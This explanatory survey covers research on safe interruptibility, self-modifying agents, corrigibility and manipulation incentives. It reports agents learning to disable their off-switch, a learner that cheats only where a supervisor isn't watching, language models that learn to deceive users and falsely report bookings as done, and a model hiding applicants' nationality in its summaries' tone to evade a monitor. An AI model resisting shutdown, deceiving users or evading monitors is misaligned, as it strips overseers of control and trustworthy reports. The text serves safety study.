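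In Q-learning, the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, whereas in Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is therefore "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa is "on-policy" because it learns the value of the policy it follows.

Suppose the hospital robot has two routes to the laboratory, where delivering a sample earns 10 points. The corridor takes two steps and passes the nurses' desk after the first. The back passage takes three steps. Half the time, a nurse at the desk presses a button that parks the robot and ends the trip without a reward. If γ is 0.9 and nobody presses the button, the corridor is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the passage 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

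Both algorithms learn that going on from the desk earns 10 and parking earns 0. They differ over what entering the corridor is worth.

| Target for entering the corridor | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse doesn't press the button | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Nurse presses the button | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Average | 9 | 4.5 |
| Route the robot learns | Corridor | Back passage |

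With Sarsa, the robot has learned to avoid the nurses. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a variant called Safe Sarsa, in which a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the agent is then forced to take a different one. At the desk, that policy would have the robot go on, so the target is 9 in both cases.

The robot must also record its actions accurately. If it logs "go on" when the button made it park, going on appears to earn 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Q-learning then assigns a value of 5 to going on and 4.5 to the corridor, so the robot chooses the passage here too.

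### Why the policy needn't be optimal

Suppose that early in training the robot wrongly estimates the value of continuing from the desk as 4. Q-learning's target for entering the corridor is then 3.6, whether or not the nurse presses the button. The robot will choose the wrong route, but not because of the interruptions. The target depends on the reward, the next situation and the current estimates, not on the probability of interruption, so a planning error can't break the guarantee by exceeding some margin.

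Optimality is relevant only because Orseau and Armstrong also prove what the agent's learning converges to. That proof requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often while its random exploration fades away. Someone who always stopped the robot at the same place could prevent this, so θ, the probability that the agent obeys the button, has to stay below 1 for a while. In one schedule that works, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a situation and obeys the button with probability 1 − 1/√n. It would have a 10% chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit and a 1% chance on its ten-thousandth.

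That is an awkward property for an emergency stop, and learning can still be very slow. If someone presses the button on every visit and there are two actions, the agent gets to explore a given action without interruption on the nth visit with probability 1/(2n), or about seven times in the first million visits. The nurses are less of an obstacle because they let the robot through half the time, so it can obey every press and still learn.

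### An ideal agent that accepts interruption

Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an uncomputable agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a program could simulate. They use an agent designed by Lattimore and Hutter because AIXI explores too little to guarantee that it becomes optimal. Their agent goes through a list of all such environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its experience. It occasionally explores at random, for longer and longer stretches.

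1. Interruptions change what the agent does, but not how the environment responds. They can never make the true environment inconsistent with the agent's experience.
2. If the agent has settled on a wrong environment whose best policy does worse in the real one, a long enough stretch of the right actions will expose the error.
3. Infinitely many exploratory stretches escape interruption, so the agent eventually discards any such environment.

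The resulting guarantee is weaker than the one for Q-learning. The agent's shortfall, averaged over time, tends to zero, but occasional lapses can continue forever. With Orseau and Armstrong's schedule, θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop orders after a million steps.

Orseau and Armstrong offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. The counterexample holds only because the agent plans as though no one will override its future actions. A planner that took the nurses into account would choose the back passage, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that policies that are optimal given the interruptions are not always safely interruptible.

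### Early tests in gridworlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two learners that used small neural networks instead of tables. The agent walks through a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. On the way it must cross a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. It can disable the interruptions by first stepping on a button, a detour that loses it four points.

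After a million steps of training, A2C, an on-policy method, had learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, had not. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed ("up") instead of the one the agent had proposed ("left").

A Q-learning agent can learn to disable the button used to interrupt it. In *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017), a simulated person sometimes pressed a button and steered the agent away from a cell where it earned 10 points per step. An agent trained without interruptions tolerated them and earned 5,655 points per trial. An agent trained with interruptions learned to go to the button and disable it, and earned 9,945. Q-learning would produce this behavior if the agent logged the moves it had chosen instead of those the operator made, though that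 is only one possible explanation. Riedl and Harrison propose switching the agent's sensors to a simulation during interruptions so that, from the agent's perspective, it keeps earning points. They acknowledge that this offers no protection if the agent can inspect and modify its own code.

### Four algorithms under supervision

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between their learners to whether they learned off-policy or on-policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. It compares Q-learning, the only off-policy method of the four, with ordinary Sarsa, a Sarsa that samples the next action from its own policy (as Safe Sarsa does), and an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that get the most reward.

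In the main test, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, but 10% of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. In either case, it can complete the task honestly, which earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward to earn one point more. Before the agent acts for real, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the agent would cheat there, the supervisor forces it to abort, which gives it −3 points.

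Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and all runs of the same algorithm produced the same policy. They also ran the button task and a second gridworld from Leike and colleagues, in which drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes most later moves random. The rewards in the table follow from the rules of the main test.

| Algorithm | Behaviour in the main test | Expected reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
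|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, cheats everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action from own policy | Chooses reality, cheats everywhere | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Chooses simulation, cheats everywhere | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Chooses reality, cheats only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The evolution strategy earns the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Q-learning earns the least because the supervisor catches it every time it actually tries to cheat. Langlois and Everitt suggest that this may make Q-learning preferable, since the developers can see that the reward is flawed.

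The whisky column shows the drawback of ignoring interruptions. A learner that assumes it will always carry out its own choices can't learn to avoid damaging itself. Designers can sometimes fix this while still ignoring interruptions by logging the intended move after whisky and the imposed move after an interruption, so that the learner treats only the whisky's effect as part of the environment. They can also apply the general idea, a learning rule that ignores one effect of the agent's actions, to incentives to influence people.

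### Where practical learners lose the guarantee

Many learners speed up training with multi-step returns, which add up several actual rewards before adding an estimate of the rest. In the corridor, a two-step target for entering is 9 if the nurse lets the robot through and 0 if she stops it. The average is 4.5, so Q-learning with two-step returns avoids the desk just as Sarsa does. Leike and colleagues saw a related effect in Rainbow, which quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three-step returns, so they switched multi-step returns off.

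Function approximation causes a subtler problem. A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each situation, so its estimates depend on which situations it has seen most. Suppose half the samples are urgent and worth 12 points, the rest are routine and worth 8, and the robot's network can't distinguish them. Without interruptions, continuing from the desk is worth 10 on average, as before. If the nurses stop the robot for three out of every four urgent samples and never for routine ones, it continues with one urgent sample for every four routine ones, and the estimate falls to (12 + 4 × 8)/5 = 8.8. The corridor then looks worth 7.92, less than the passage at 8.1, even though every record is accurate and the robot uses Q-learning's update rule. Rainbow's success shows that networks don't always fail this way, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they won't.

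The convergence theorem describes only the limit, so finite training can also produce different behavior. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* reports that learning on the off-switch task was extremely slow with the rates used in the proofs, so Langlois and Everitt used a fixed rate instead. Individual runs of the modified Sarsa then fluctuated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone.

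### Several agents learning together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over the driving and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob's car, behind him, learns to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to brake.

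Several agents learning together may never settle on an optimal policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues drop optimality from the definition. They require that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions don't change the probabilities of each update, given the current estimates, situation and action. They prove that Q-learning agents meet these requirements if each one sees what all the others do and learns values for combinations of actions. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have over a million.

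Agents that track only their own actions fail even in a simple game. Two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Operators sometimes force agent A to pick 0 and agent B to pick 1. If B already prefers 1, it picks 0 only when it is exploring and isn't interrupted. This has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the exploration rate and θ is the probability of interruption. With ε = 0.2, A's choice of 0 earns a point 10% of the time without interruptions and 1% of the time when θ is 0.9. A doesn't track B's actions, so it can't attribute the drop to B's interruptions and learns that 0 is a worse choice.

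El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signalling to every agent when any of them is interrupted and discarding that step. The proof assumes that interruptions depend only on the current situation, not on what happens next, because discarding steps based on their outcome would distort what the agents learn. All these results are theorems about agents that store their learned values in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, warning that a network might overfit to the situations that interruptions push agents into.

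### Tests on language models

Recent studies have put language models in the off-switch gridworld, but they don't test learning rules. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version without training them on it. The best scorer, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, walked straight into the interruption cell because it mistook the cell for an item to collect. When it was interrupted, it concluded that it had picked the item up. The benchmark counts this as safe behaviour, but it is little evidence of what the model would do if it understood the cell.

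In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had models revise their own written instructions between attempts while their weights stayed fixed. With a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the twelve-step route over the button instead of the eight-step direct route in the episodes that were not interrupted. When it also received a warning each time it stepped on the button, it learned to take the direct route. Gemini 3 Flash seldom pressed the button under any method. Because of the warnings, this tests whether a model can work out a rule from feedback, whereas a safely interruptible learner needs no feedback about the button.

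One of Gallego's comparisons comes closer, because the models revised their instructions using only the rewards, which interruptions had lowered in some episodes. Claude pressed the button, but it also pressed it when its instructions were fixed, so interruptions during learning can't explain the behavior. A language model may work out what a button does from the task description, and a learning rule that ignores interruptions wouldn't prevent that.

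To test safe interruptibility, researchers would have to train the same model with and without interruptions and compare the results. Çağatan and Zhao did train smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on other gridworlds. Their method, GRPO, samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that earn more than the rest. In the corridor, it would favour the back passage, because trips that a nurse stops earn nothing. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning it adjusts a policy directly instead of learning a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, in one further experiment. It behaved differently from their four other algorithms, in a way they did not yet know how to characterize.

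## Whether small errors grow when an agent can modify itself

If an agent can rewrite its own software, a safety guarantee for the current version may not cover the next one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that one kind of perfect optimizer loses nothing by having this ability. However, an agent that plans almost perfectly can eventually lose everything if it can modify itself. Some researchers still expect an agent that accepts correction to improve with each revision.

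### Why a perfect optimizer can safely rewrite itself

At every step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy it will use for its next choice. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways the agent might judge a future in which it has changed.

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. It does best by adopting goals that count every outcome as perfect. A chess program of this kind that found a bug giving it access to its own goals would use it to award itself full marks forever.
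- An ignorant agent uses its present goals but assumes that it will keep its present policy. It sees no difference between one rewrite and another, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its present goals and predicts how the new policy will behave. The chess program would leave its goals alone, because a successor with full marks would have no reason to win.

The theorem covers realistic agents. If the first policy is optimal, every policy that the agent later installs also acts optimally by the original goals, in every situation the agent actually reaches. The value of taking action a and installing policy π′ is

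Q(a, π′) = E[u + γV(π′)],

where u is the utility from this step and V(π′) is the value, by the agent's present goals, of letting π′ take over. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. Suppose the current policy is optimal but installs a π′ that acts suboptimally after some observation.
2. Installing the original policy would have been at least as good after every other observation and better after that one.
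3. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so installing π′ has a strictly lower expected value.
4. An optimal policy never chooses an option with a strictly lower value, so it can't have installed π′.

The fourth step needs perfection. A nearly optimal policy may choose a worse option if the difference is small enough.

Even a perfect optimizer may replace its policy with a different one that serves its goals equally well, and the change could remove a safety property that has no margin. For example, the hospital robot with two equally good routes could install a version of itself that always avoids the nurses' desk.

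Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will also resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal, and that an agent meant to learn its goals over time may rewrite itself to stop learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) proposes scoring each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected any updates, so that the agent has no reason to reject them. The resulting goals also discourage deliberate self-modification, and they produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models given them as prompts.

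### Four kinds of error

Tětek and colleagues study imperfect agents in the same model. Utility is between 0 and 1 at each step, so an agent can get at most 1/(1−γ) in total, or 100 at γ = 0.99. The table gives the most an agent can lose, and its examples use ε = 0.01.

| Error | Worst-case loss | Example at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε at each step | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 |
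| Discount factor γ when the right one is γ* | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1−γ*) | 42, if the agent uses 0.98 |
| Planning error of ε at the start | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) at step t | 0.01 at first, 100 after 917 steps |

In the third row, k is the number of steps in which the agent's discounting halves the value of a reward.

The first three errors do no more harm with self-modification than without it. The agent still optimizes perfectly by its own standards, so Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies, and each version passes on the same slightly wrong goals, beliefs or discount factor.

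These errors can still cause large losses. Suppose an agent earns a point per step until an accident ends its rewards for good. It believes that each of two actions carries a 1% risk of an accident, but one is actually safe and the other carries a 2% risk. It may take the risky action every time, and so lose about 66 of a possible 100 discounted points. An agent that discounts at 0.98 instead of the correct 0.99 may choose a point per step for about 34 steps and nothing afterwards over nothing for 34 steps and a point per step from then on. It values the two about equally, but at 0.99 the second is worth about 42 points more.

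### How a planning error compounds

Discounting makes a distant loss look small. If the agent will lose δ from step t onwards, the loss counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. An agent within ε of optimal at the start can therefore accept any later loss up to

δ = ε/γ^(t−1).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this limit grows tenfold about every 229 steps. After about 917 steps it reaches 100, the most reward the agent could still receive.

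Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, each of its first 917 policies earns a full point and installs the next policy, while the 918th and all later ones earn nothing. The loss measured from the start is 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or just under 0.01, so the first policy counts as nearly optimal even though it leads to complete failure.

An agent that can't rewrite itself avoids this if it plans to within 0.01 in every situation, because it still plans that well at step 918. The self-modifying agent was guaranteed to plan well only at the start, and by step 918 it has a different policy. Nayebi's bound for repeated decisions grows at the same rate for a similar reason.

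Reducing the planning error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, delays the worst case by about 458 steps but does not prevent it. Heavier discounting makes it happen sooner. At γ = 0.9, an agent with a planning error of 0.01 can lose everything after 66 steps.

The limit also applies only to the average loss. Suppose one observation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at the first step. The agent could install a policy that earns nothing after that observation, so it would lose 99 points if the observation occurred. The expected loss is only 0.0099, so the agent still counts as nearly optimal.

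These delayed losses don't matter to someone who cares only about discounted reward measured from the start, since that loss never exceeds ε. But designers may use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. If they care as much about the agent's tenth year as its first, the delayed losses matter to them.

### How likely is the worst case?

Several of Tětek and colleagues' assumptions make deterioration more likely. The agent can install any policy at any time, its goals neither reward nor punish self-modification, and nobody outside can correct it. They also look for the worst agent that fits the definition, and stress that not every such agent will do as badly.

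The example from Tětek and colleagues needs a policy that works for 917 steps and then fails, and nothing in the model explains why an agent would choose one. Random planning mistakes might be less harmful, or they might cause trouble much earlier in a few cases. Tětek and colleagues leave that analysis to future work. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own planning errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. They doubt that this knowledge would necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

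The growth of errors depends on discounting. If an agent ran for a fixed number of steps and weighted them all equally, it would count a later loss at full size in advance, so the average loss from any point on could not exceed ε.

### The basin of attraction

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2017 post, also titled *Corrigibility*, that errors can shrink as AI systems change. Most agents want successors that share their own preferences, so a mistake in those preferences persists, but a corrigible agent wants successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it is slightly wrong about what the overseer prefers, it can predict that the overseer would want the mistake corrected. Christiano describes this as a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes, meaning that small errors tend to be corrected instead of growing.

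Suppose that an agent helps its overseer remove half of the agent's error in each revision, and that each revision also adds 1 unit of new error. An agent that starts with 8 units of error goes to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75, and settles at 2. Now suppose that an agent with more than 10 units of error no longer wants to be corrected. If it starts at 11, the overseer no longer removes any error and each revision still adds 1 unit, so the error grows to 12, then 13, and keeps rising. The designers can therefore start with some error, as long as it is no more than 10 units.

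Christiano argues that designers can start inside the basin because the basic preferences are easy to predict. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of people to work out that someone who presses the off button wants it off, or that they would object to being misled. More capable systems should make these predictions more accurately.

Christiano's argument applies to an agent that defers because its overseer wants it to. He thinks deference is fragile if the agent defers only to serve long-term values it shares with the overseer, because a slight difference in those values would turn the agent and overseer into adversaries. He also accepts that some small changes to an agent would push it out of the basin of attraction, and that corrigibility learned in training may fail in unfamiliar situations.

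Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the researchers who introduced corrigibility, worried that a principle that works in a weak AI might produce extreme behaviour when a much more intelligent system reconsiders it. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons rather than be a principle it examines. That may be true of some systems, but it is an assumption about their design that the argument for the basin doesn't establish.

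A commenter on the post raised a different problem. Showing that the agent is safe would require ruling out every sequence of changes in which the overseer prefers each step to the one before but the final result is terrible. The basin argument gives the agent a reason to seek approval for each change, but that doesn't rule out such a sequence.

### When the overseer is wrong

Overseers can have mistaken values too. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, gives examples of people who put too much weight on a current ideology or prefer advisers who agree with them. An AI that corrects itself towards these people's preferences may preserve their mistakes. Dai argues that a corrigible AI is safe only if there is also a basin of attraction around human values, so that people and AI together move towards better ones. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to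 learn human values directly might not need to get them exactly right either, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

One commenter replied that the basin might be narrow in some respects and wide in others. People who reason well can correct many errors in their values, so getting the method of reasoning right might matter more than getting each value right. Another thought the advantage of corrigibility was that mistakes could still be corrected, whereas an AI that had learned the wrong values might make them permanent. Dai wasn't convinced, because overseers who don't want to reconsider their beliefs could also make their mistakes permanent, and designers might be able to inspect what a value-learning AI had learned and see that it was unsafe.

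### Flaws that tests don't find

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that developers will run out of visible problems to fix before they have fixed the important ones. He compares them to engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare it for that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

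An AI that defers to people may stop doing so after it has helped run many large research projects, learned from them and redesigned parts of itself. It may have deferred out of something like habit, and stop once it examines its reasons. Or it may defer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does, which will happen less and less often. Developers could train away any bad behaviour they observed, but this might only teach the system to behave well when tested.

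In the earlier calculation, hidden flaws are errors that nobody removes. Suppose 0.2 of each new unit of error is undetectable. Even if the agent starts with no error, its total error passes 10 after 43 revisions, although the error that tests can detect never exceeds 1.6.

A commenter asked why a corrigible AI couldn't report these problems as they began to appear. Gillen agreed that it sometimes could, but expected most of the changes to happen too quickly, since an agent that notices it doesn't endorse a habit may drop it at once. The commenter answered that people often lose religious faith in stages, with doubts they could report along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison and agreed that watching for such doubts can sometimes work.

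Gillen considers iterative development "near guaranteed to fail". The evidence is an exercise of imagining flaws that would pass every test and cause harm later, then estimating how plausible each one is. Gillen acknowledges that searching for failures can overestimate the risk, and that an incomplete understanding of future AI makes the estimate harder. The exercise gives good reason to distrust a clean test record, but it can't justify near certainty that iterative development will fail.

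### Corrigibility as the only goal

The researcher Max Harms developed Christiano's idea into a strategy called CAST, for "corrigibility as singular target". As Gillen describes it, the AI's basic goal is to empower the people in charge of it without manipulating them. Harms wanted this to be the only goal because other goals would give the AI reasons to seek power and resist correction. Corrigibility also seemed much simpler than human values, and so easier to get roughly right through training.

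Harms later found a serious error in the formula that CAST used to measure how much power the AI gives people. The formula compares two imagined cases. In the first, a person's orders usually don't match their real values, and the AI gains points for carrying the orders out well. In the second, the orders do match, and the AI loses points for any good that results. The AI could therefore get the highest score by obeying people when their orders don't match their values and making the world as bad as possible when they do. People's orders usually do reflect their values, so they would experience the second behavior. Harms considered no longer subtracting points in the second case but recommended discarding the formula.

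Harms also came to think that the basin metaphor obscures how much two systems can differ in design even when they behave almost equally corrigibly. Turning a nearly corrigible system into a fully corrigible one might therefore require a new architecture, and a change that large could add more error than it removes. One reply was that small changes might be enough, and that developers who made a large one would just have to take care to land in the basin again. But they would need a way to tell whether they had. Harms now expects tests to stop revealing flaws long before a system is reliably corrigible, unless researchers develop a much better theory of how AI systems reason. Harms still considers CAST the most promising approach.

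### Outside correction

Tětek and colleagues' theorem assumes that nobody corrects the agent, so it is consistent with Christiano's conclusion. The errors also differ, since Christiano expects overseers to correct the agent's mistakes about what they want, whereas the errors that compound in the theorem are in the agent's planning. An agent that wanted to stay corrigible could still install a successor that would stop accepting correction 917 steps later, because the harm would look negligible in advance.

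Regular checks would prevent this. Suppose someone checked every 100 steps that the agent's plan was within 0.01 of optimal from its current situation, and repaired the agent if it wasn't. The average loss could then never exceed 0.01/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.027. The agent in Tětek and colleagues' example would fail the first check, because its planned collapse would already count as a loss of about 0.027, above the 0.01 limit. But the checker would have to detect a failure still 817 steps away, and the agent would have to allow the repair.

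## Removing the incentive to manipulate people

Checking an agent's plans works only if the checkers can judge them independently, but an agent that benefits from their approval has a reason to influence their judgement. Research on incentives defines manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs, preferences or feedback because doing so serves the agent's objective. If designers could build an agent that gains nothing from such influence, they wouldn't have to list every kind of influence that is wrong.

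Proofs that a design removes an agent's incentive to manipulate people mostly hold even if the agent isn't optimal, as long as its reward doesn't depend on its influence over them. Training processes often break that condition.

### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as a set of variables, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for an algorithm that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. It has these arrows:

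- original opinions → the algorithm's model of those opinions → choice of posts
- original opinions → later opinions
- choice of posts → later opinions → clicks
- choice of posts → clicks

The algorithm's decision affects the user's later opinions, which in turn affect its reward, so the algorithm may earn more reward by changing those opinions. For example, it might stir up strong emotions because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

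The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if choosing its effect on them separately from all its other effects would change its expected reward, whichever optimal policy it follows. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a path from the decision through the variable to the reward. The user's original opinions also matter to the agent, but it can't change them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that an earlier definition overstated agents' incentives by including events they couldn't bring about.

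Suppose the algorithm can show a user one of two feeds.

| Feed | Click rate if the user's opinions stay the same | Actual click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 50% | 50% |
| Inflammatory | 45% | 65% |

An algorithm rewarded for actual clicks shows the inflammatory feed. If the user instead had the opinions the useful feed would have produced, the click rate would fall from 65% to 45%, so the algorithm has a control incentive on the user's opinions.

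If there is no path from people's opinions to the agent's reward, changing those opinions can't affect the reward under any policy. Planning errors therefore can't create an incentive to manipulate people. But this proof doesn't show that manipulation would lower the reward, so the agent may do equally well whether or not it manipulates people.

The diagram also has to be right, since one missing arrow can hide a path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram can't show how strong an incentive is.

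### What models learn from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model can increase its reward by manipulating users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In the booking task, for instance, a model would say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

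When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. Someone who read 100 random conversations would see only two vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad responses. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. The experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate from feedback alone, but they used simulated users, so they can't establish how often real people would reward such behaviour.

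### Three ways to cut the path

Researchers have proposed several designs that remove a path through which an agent could earn reward by manipulating people. The proof for each design relies only on that path being absent.

| Design | Path it removes | Path it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by the current reward function | Through changes to the reward function | Through anything else that the function rewards |
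| Path-specific objectives | Through variables the designers choose | Through variables they overlook |
| Short horizons | Through later rewards | Through the evaluation of the present step |

An agent that uses its current reward function judges every future by the goals it has now, like the realistic agent that can safely rewrite itself. It therefore gains nothing by persuading people to give it a more generous function. Everitt, Hutter and others analysed this design in work on reward tampering. Like the realistic agent, it may still resist correction. It could try to persuade people to leave its function alone, because a new function would change its later actions and so lower its score under the old one. Designers can remove this incentive too by having the agent plan as if its function will never change, much as a Q-learner ignores interruptions. But if the function counts clicks, the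 agent can still gain by changing the user's opinions.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed path-specific objectives in 2022 for cases where an agent should not use certain variables, which they call delicate, as a means to an end. The agent maximizes only the part of its effect on reward that doesn't pass through those variables. In the example, it would compare the click rates for unchanged opinions and choose the useful feed, which has a rate of 50%, against 45% for the other feed.

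Nobody can observe how often an unchanged user would click on the inflammatory feed, so the agent has to estimate it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. They warn that this model must predict the original user's clicks, excluding the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

Suppose the model includes a fraction s of the 20 points that the inflammatory feed gains by changing opinions. The feed's score is then 45 + 20s, so the recommender always chooses it if s is more than a quarter. With many similar feeds to choose from, a much smaller error could be enough.

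### One step at a time

Shortening an agent's horizon removes paths by which manipulating people could increase its reward, without requiring designers to specify which variables are delicate. An agent with a discount factor of 0 maximizes only its immediate reward, so it has no incentive to influence someone today in order to earn more tomorrow. But it also has no incentive to do useful work whose benefits come later.

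Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by having an overseer judge each action's prospects. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In situation s, the agent is trained to choose the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the future. The agent can learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look good to the overseer.

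In the causal influence diagram for this design, no path runs from the present action to any later reward that counts, so the agent has no control incentive on later situations or rewards. It still has a control incentive on the present approval, and may gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. MONA therefore removes the incentive to use one step to set up a deception that earns reward in a later step, but not the incentive to flatter or mislead a rater within a single step.

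Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing tests.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. The first reward covers whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem.
- **Reviewing loans.** The same model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the right decision matches nationality every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time.
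- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera is meant to end the task after the first box, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better code. Farquhar and colleagues had to prompt the model to program badly at the start, because it was already good at these problems. They acknowledge that this prompting probably affected how it learned.

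In the loan task, the ordinary model made better decisions than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's didn't. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

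In the grid, the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents that optimized over a long enough horizon blocked the camera. Noisier approval made the task harder to complete with a short horizon. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizon was long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to cheat by blocking the camera.

A further experiment was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude across a series of auctions, and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the bidders tried several forms of collusion, including signalling their limits through their opening bids, but never settled on one.

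### What short horizons give up

MONA's performance depends on its overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the value an optimal policy would get from the next situation onwards, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value an expert would get, the agent does at least as well as the expert. By the same argument as for a learner with slightly wrong value estimates, if the approvals are within ε of the optimal values, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in total reward, where γ is the discount factor of the original task, so the maximum loss is proportional to the error.

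The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this drawback, and because people could still detect most cheating, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

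Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't cheat over several steps. It may take the first step of a cheat because that step happens to earn approval, then reach a point where finishing the cheat is also rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues think that stumbling on a cheat this way is much less dangerous than searching for one.

### Approval that depends on results

An overseer who sees an action's results before approving it restores the path that MONA removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and approved the summary if the decision was right. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this led the frozen copy to better decisions.

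Even basing approval on a forecast can restore the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the overseer uses a prediction market in which traders bet on how much reward the agent will get. If the traders notice the hidden nationality, they will correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why the prediction is high.

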